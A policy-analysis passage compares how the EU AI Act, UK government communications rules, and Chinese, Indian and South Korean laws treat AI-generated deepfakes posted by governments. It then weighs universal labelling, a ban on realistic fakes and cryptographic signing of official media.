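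Penalties for public bodies may be weak. A publisher that breaks Article 50 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or, for a large company, up to 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000. For national public bodies, Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far fines apply. A country could therefore exempt its ministries from fines for an unlabelled deepfake, even if a political party could be fined millions for the same video.

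Anyone can complain to the national authority that enforces the rule. Member states choose these authorities, so a complaint about a ministry goes to a regulator that the ministry's government chose. A regulator willing to embarrass the government could still investigate and publish its findings, but the Act makes it much easier to punish an advertiser than a prime minister's office.

In principle, the duty to label deepfakes also applies to governments outside Europe. The European Commission includes foreign deployers who post deepfakes on the globally accessible internet, because they can foresee that Europeans will see them. Under this interpretation, the Russian embassy in South Africa should have labelled its picture of Vladimir Putin with other leaders in September 2026. The White House should also have labelled the Kharg Island video if its staff made it.

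A European regulator is very unlikely to fine either of them. States are generally immune from each other's courts for their official acts. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and American lawyers could argue that this exclusion covers the Kharg video. A public post is a poor example of an exclusively military use, but nobody is likely to test the point in court.

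### Codes for press offices

The UK does not legally require labels on AI-generated content, according to *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* (2026), the law firm RPC's summary of a House of Commons Library briefing. The UK's main restriction on official pictures is the generative AI policy, last updated on 1 August 2025, of Government Communications, the civil service's communications profession.

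The policy commits government communicators to "not creating content that misleads" and forbids them from altering existing digital content in a way that removes or replaces its original meaning. This is stricter than the EU rule, because labeling a misleading picture does not make it acceptable under the policy. For example, the policy would forbid a British department from using AI to add tears to an arrest photograph.

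Communicators must get a person's written consent before they use AI to replicate that person's likeness. They must also publish a record of that consent, for example on a government website and in the content's description. Ukraine's foreign ministry could probably have met this standard with Victoria Shi, since Rosalie Nombre took part voluntarily and the ministry announced the arrangement. A fake video of an opposition leader would not meet it, because the leader would not have consented.

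The policy is much weaker on other AI content. Government Communications promises to "carefully consider" its other uses of generative AI, and to declare them when this "supports the key messages of a campaign". This is the wrong test because a press office has the least reason to disclose its use of AI when disclosure would make a campaign less convincing, which may be when the public most needs to know.

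The policy permits some fairly persuasive material. Communicators can use AI to make regional versions of campaign videos, or before-and-after pictures of government projects. A picture of a rebuilt high street might accurately illustrate a plan, but a resident who saw it without a label could think the work was finished. The ban on misleading content should prevent this, but the press office decides whether its own pictures are misleading.

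The policy requires human oversight but sets out no penalty for breaking the rules. It applies to government communicators and their contractors and suppliers, so it would not stop a minister from posting a deepfake on a party or personal account. In Hungary, much of the worst material appeared on such accounts.

Canada's Treasury Board guide on generative AI asks federal institutions to identify content they have produced with it, a broader request than Britain's. Australia's policy on AI in government instead requires agencies to publish a statement about how they use AI. This statement is useful to auditors and researchers, but someone looking at a particular picture can't use it to learn whether the picture was AI-generated.

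### China, India and South Korea

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover AI-generated text, images, audio and video, whether or not they look realistic. AI services must add hidden data to the file and, in many cases, a visible label. People who post AI content must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden data and add their own warnings. The measures contain no exemption for state bodies that post as ordinary users, so a ministry should have to declare the AI pictures it posts. But the regulators are part of the state, and a central government is unlikely to let them enforce the rules in ways that embarrass it.

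India's February 2026 rules on realistic synthetic media bind online companies. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, check the answers and label the synthetic content they find. The rules would affect a ministry only as a user of a platform. The government, however, has considerable power over platforms, which must remove unlawful content within three hours of receiving a valid order from a court or the government.

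South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to disclose that their output comes from AI, with a clearer notice for realistic material. A state body can count as such a business if it offers an AI service, but it is normally only a user if it makes a poster with somebody else's image generator. The Act does not require users to label what they publish.

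### The rules compared

| Rule | Who is bound | What triggers it | Exceptions | Form | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(4), deepfakes | Professional users of AI, including public authorities | Making a realistic image, audio or video that falsely appears authentic | Authorised crime-fighting; lighter duty for evident satire and art | Clear label at first sight; the code suggests "AI" on the picture | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; states decide for public bodies |
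| UK government policy | Government communicators and suppliers | Misleading AI content, changed meaning, or use of a person's likeness | None stated for satire | Ban on misleading content; consent and a public record for likenesses | None stated |
| China, labelling measures | AI services, platforms and people who post | Any AI-generated content | Services can supply files without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility | Visible label and hidden data | Penalties under other laws |
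| India, 2026 rules | AI tools and platforms | Realistic synthetic media | Routine editing in good faith | Prominent label and lasting data in the file | Platform can lose its legal protection for users' posts |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Businesses that offer AI | Generative output, especially if realistic | Less intrusive notice for art | Notice that users can recognise | Fines up to 30 million won, suspended for at least the first year |

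India and South Korea mostly regulate the companies that make or carry synthetic media. A few dozen companies are easier to supervise than millions of users, but under this approach a government can publish a deceptive picture and leave a platform to deal with the legal consequences.

### An altered photograph and a cartoon

The White House has posted AI pictures of two real women crying: Nekima Levy Armstrong, in the altered arrest photograph, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, dressed as Madonna in *Evita*. If a government department in the EU, Britain or China made and posted similar pictures today, the rules would treat them quite differently.

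In the EU, the altered arrest photograph would need the ordinary label, because the tears change what viewers believe about a real event and nothing in the picture makes it evident that the image is a joke. The department could comply by putting "AI" in the corner, without mentioning the tears. The White House's caption might cause more trouble, because it arguably presented the suspect as guilty, and a separate EU directive bars public authorities from doing that before a court has convicted the person.

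The *Evita* picture would need at most a lighter disclosure, perhaps in the post's description, because the costume and setting make the mockery clear. If the department had published it as an obvious drawing, the picture would not be a deepfake and would need no label.

The British policy would prohibit the arrest photograph with or without a label. It would probably prohibit the *Evita* picture too, because the senator would be unlikely to consent in writing to the use of her likeness. A civil servant would also have a problem under the Civil Service Code, which requires political impartiality. The policy is the strictest on both pictures, but an official who ignored it would not face a fine.

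China's measures would require both pictures to be declared as AI-generated. The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't depend on whether a picture is realistic or humorous, but this also means the label would not help anyone tell the false record of an arrest from the joke.

### Label everything synthetic

The best argument for labelling all synthetic media is that nobody has to decide what looks realistic or counts as a joke. Generators and platforms can also do much of the labelling automatically, as China's measures require. A small mark in the corner takes very little away from official cartoons, even for people who enjoy them.

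But universal labels would put the same mark on a faked military attack and on an AI avatar that translates a health warning into sign language. People may learn to ignore the mark, or they may start to doubt the health warning. The REAL Act's disclaimers also risk being ignored.

Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments suggest that labels also fail to prevent much of the damage, so an official can obey a labelling law and still humiliate someone.

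Automatic labels create another danger in countries that punish criticism. China requires hidden data that identifies the service that made a file and can include a reference number for the content. The authorities could use this data to help trace a satirist. A rule that applied only to official accounts would avoid this danger, because the public has a right to know who made a government's pictures.

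### Forbid realistic depictions of events that did not happen

A ban deals directly with the main harm. Officials can make almost any legitimate point in other ways, such as drawings, speeches and genuine photographs, so they would lose little by giving up realistic fakes. A ban would also make it easier for a junior press officer to resist a bad idea from above, because "We are not allowed to do that" is a stronger answer than "we would have to put a label on it."

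South Korea's election law bans campaigning with realistic AI-generated deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labeled, and offenders can face up to seven years in prison. The ban applies to ordinary citizens as well as candidates, and prison is a frightening penalty for a voter who shares a parody. The case for a ban is much stronger when it covers only people who speak for the state.

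Even then, the ban would need exceptions. A flood agency might want a realistic video of water filling a street, and police might replace a witness's face to protect the witness. Neither is meant to deceive, but both show something that did not happen. The simplest solution would be to allow a realistic depiction if it serves a stated public purpose and the picture itself makes clear what is simulated. Governments would stretch the first condition, so the rule would depend mostly on the second.

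Defence ministries would also want an exception, since the laws of war allow commanders to deceive an enemy. That is a good reason to exempt a battlefield decoy but not a president's social media account, because a fake attack posted there deceives the president's own citizens.

A ban on synthetic fakes would not stop officials from misleading people with real footage, such as the cut clip of Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi. A rule against any materially misleading picture or recording would cover such footage, but it would also draw regulators into more political arguments. They could start with the clearest cases, such as altered photographs of people in custody and invented military attacks, where they can usually establish the facts.

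### Sign genuine official material

A government can attach a cryptographic signature to its genuine material, so that anything without one looks suspicious. Unlike disclosure rules, which rely on people who make fakes to label them, signing can start without the cooperation of AI companies, foreign governments or forgers.

Progress on authenticating official media seems slow. In May 2026 a British MP asked what the government's communications service was doing to add cryptographic authentication and watermarks to official media. In *Disinformation*, Thomas-Symonds (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office that the service used AI tools, verification systems and "third-party brand safety tools" to keep official content in safe and authentic surroundings. Brand safety tools are designed to help advertisers avoid appearing beside unsuitable material, so they do not help someone check a forwarded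 video.

Unsigned material stands out only if almost all genuine material has a signature that reaches the viewer. Imagine 1,000 videos that claim to come from a ministry, of which 950 are genuine and 50 are forgeries without a valid signature:

| Genuine videos that reach viewers with a signature | Unsigned genuine videos | Forgeries | Chance that an unsigned video is a forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
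| 99% | About 10 | 50 | 84% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |

A missing signature is a strong warning when 99% of a ministry's videos carry one. It is almost useless when only 50% do, because people told to reject unsigned videos would reject hundreds of the ministry's own. Social media platforms have often removed signed records from uploads, so even a ministry that signs everything could end up in the bottom row. Governments would have to persuade or require platforms to preserve signatures before advising the public to rely on them.

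The more basic objection is that a press office can also sign an altered picture. Its signature could even make a false post on a genuine account more convincing, by giving viewers a technical reason to trust the picture.

A better rule would require the official photographer's camera to digitally sign each picture, and the press office to publish the signed original beside any materially edited copy. Anyone could then compare the two files and see that the tears on Levy Armstrong's face had been added. The rule would not expose staged scenes, and officials could not apply it to footage they received from bystanders.
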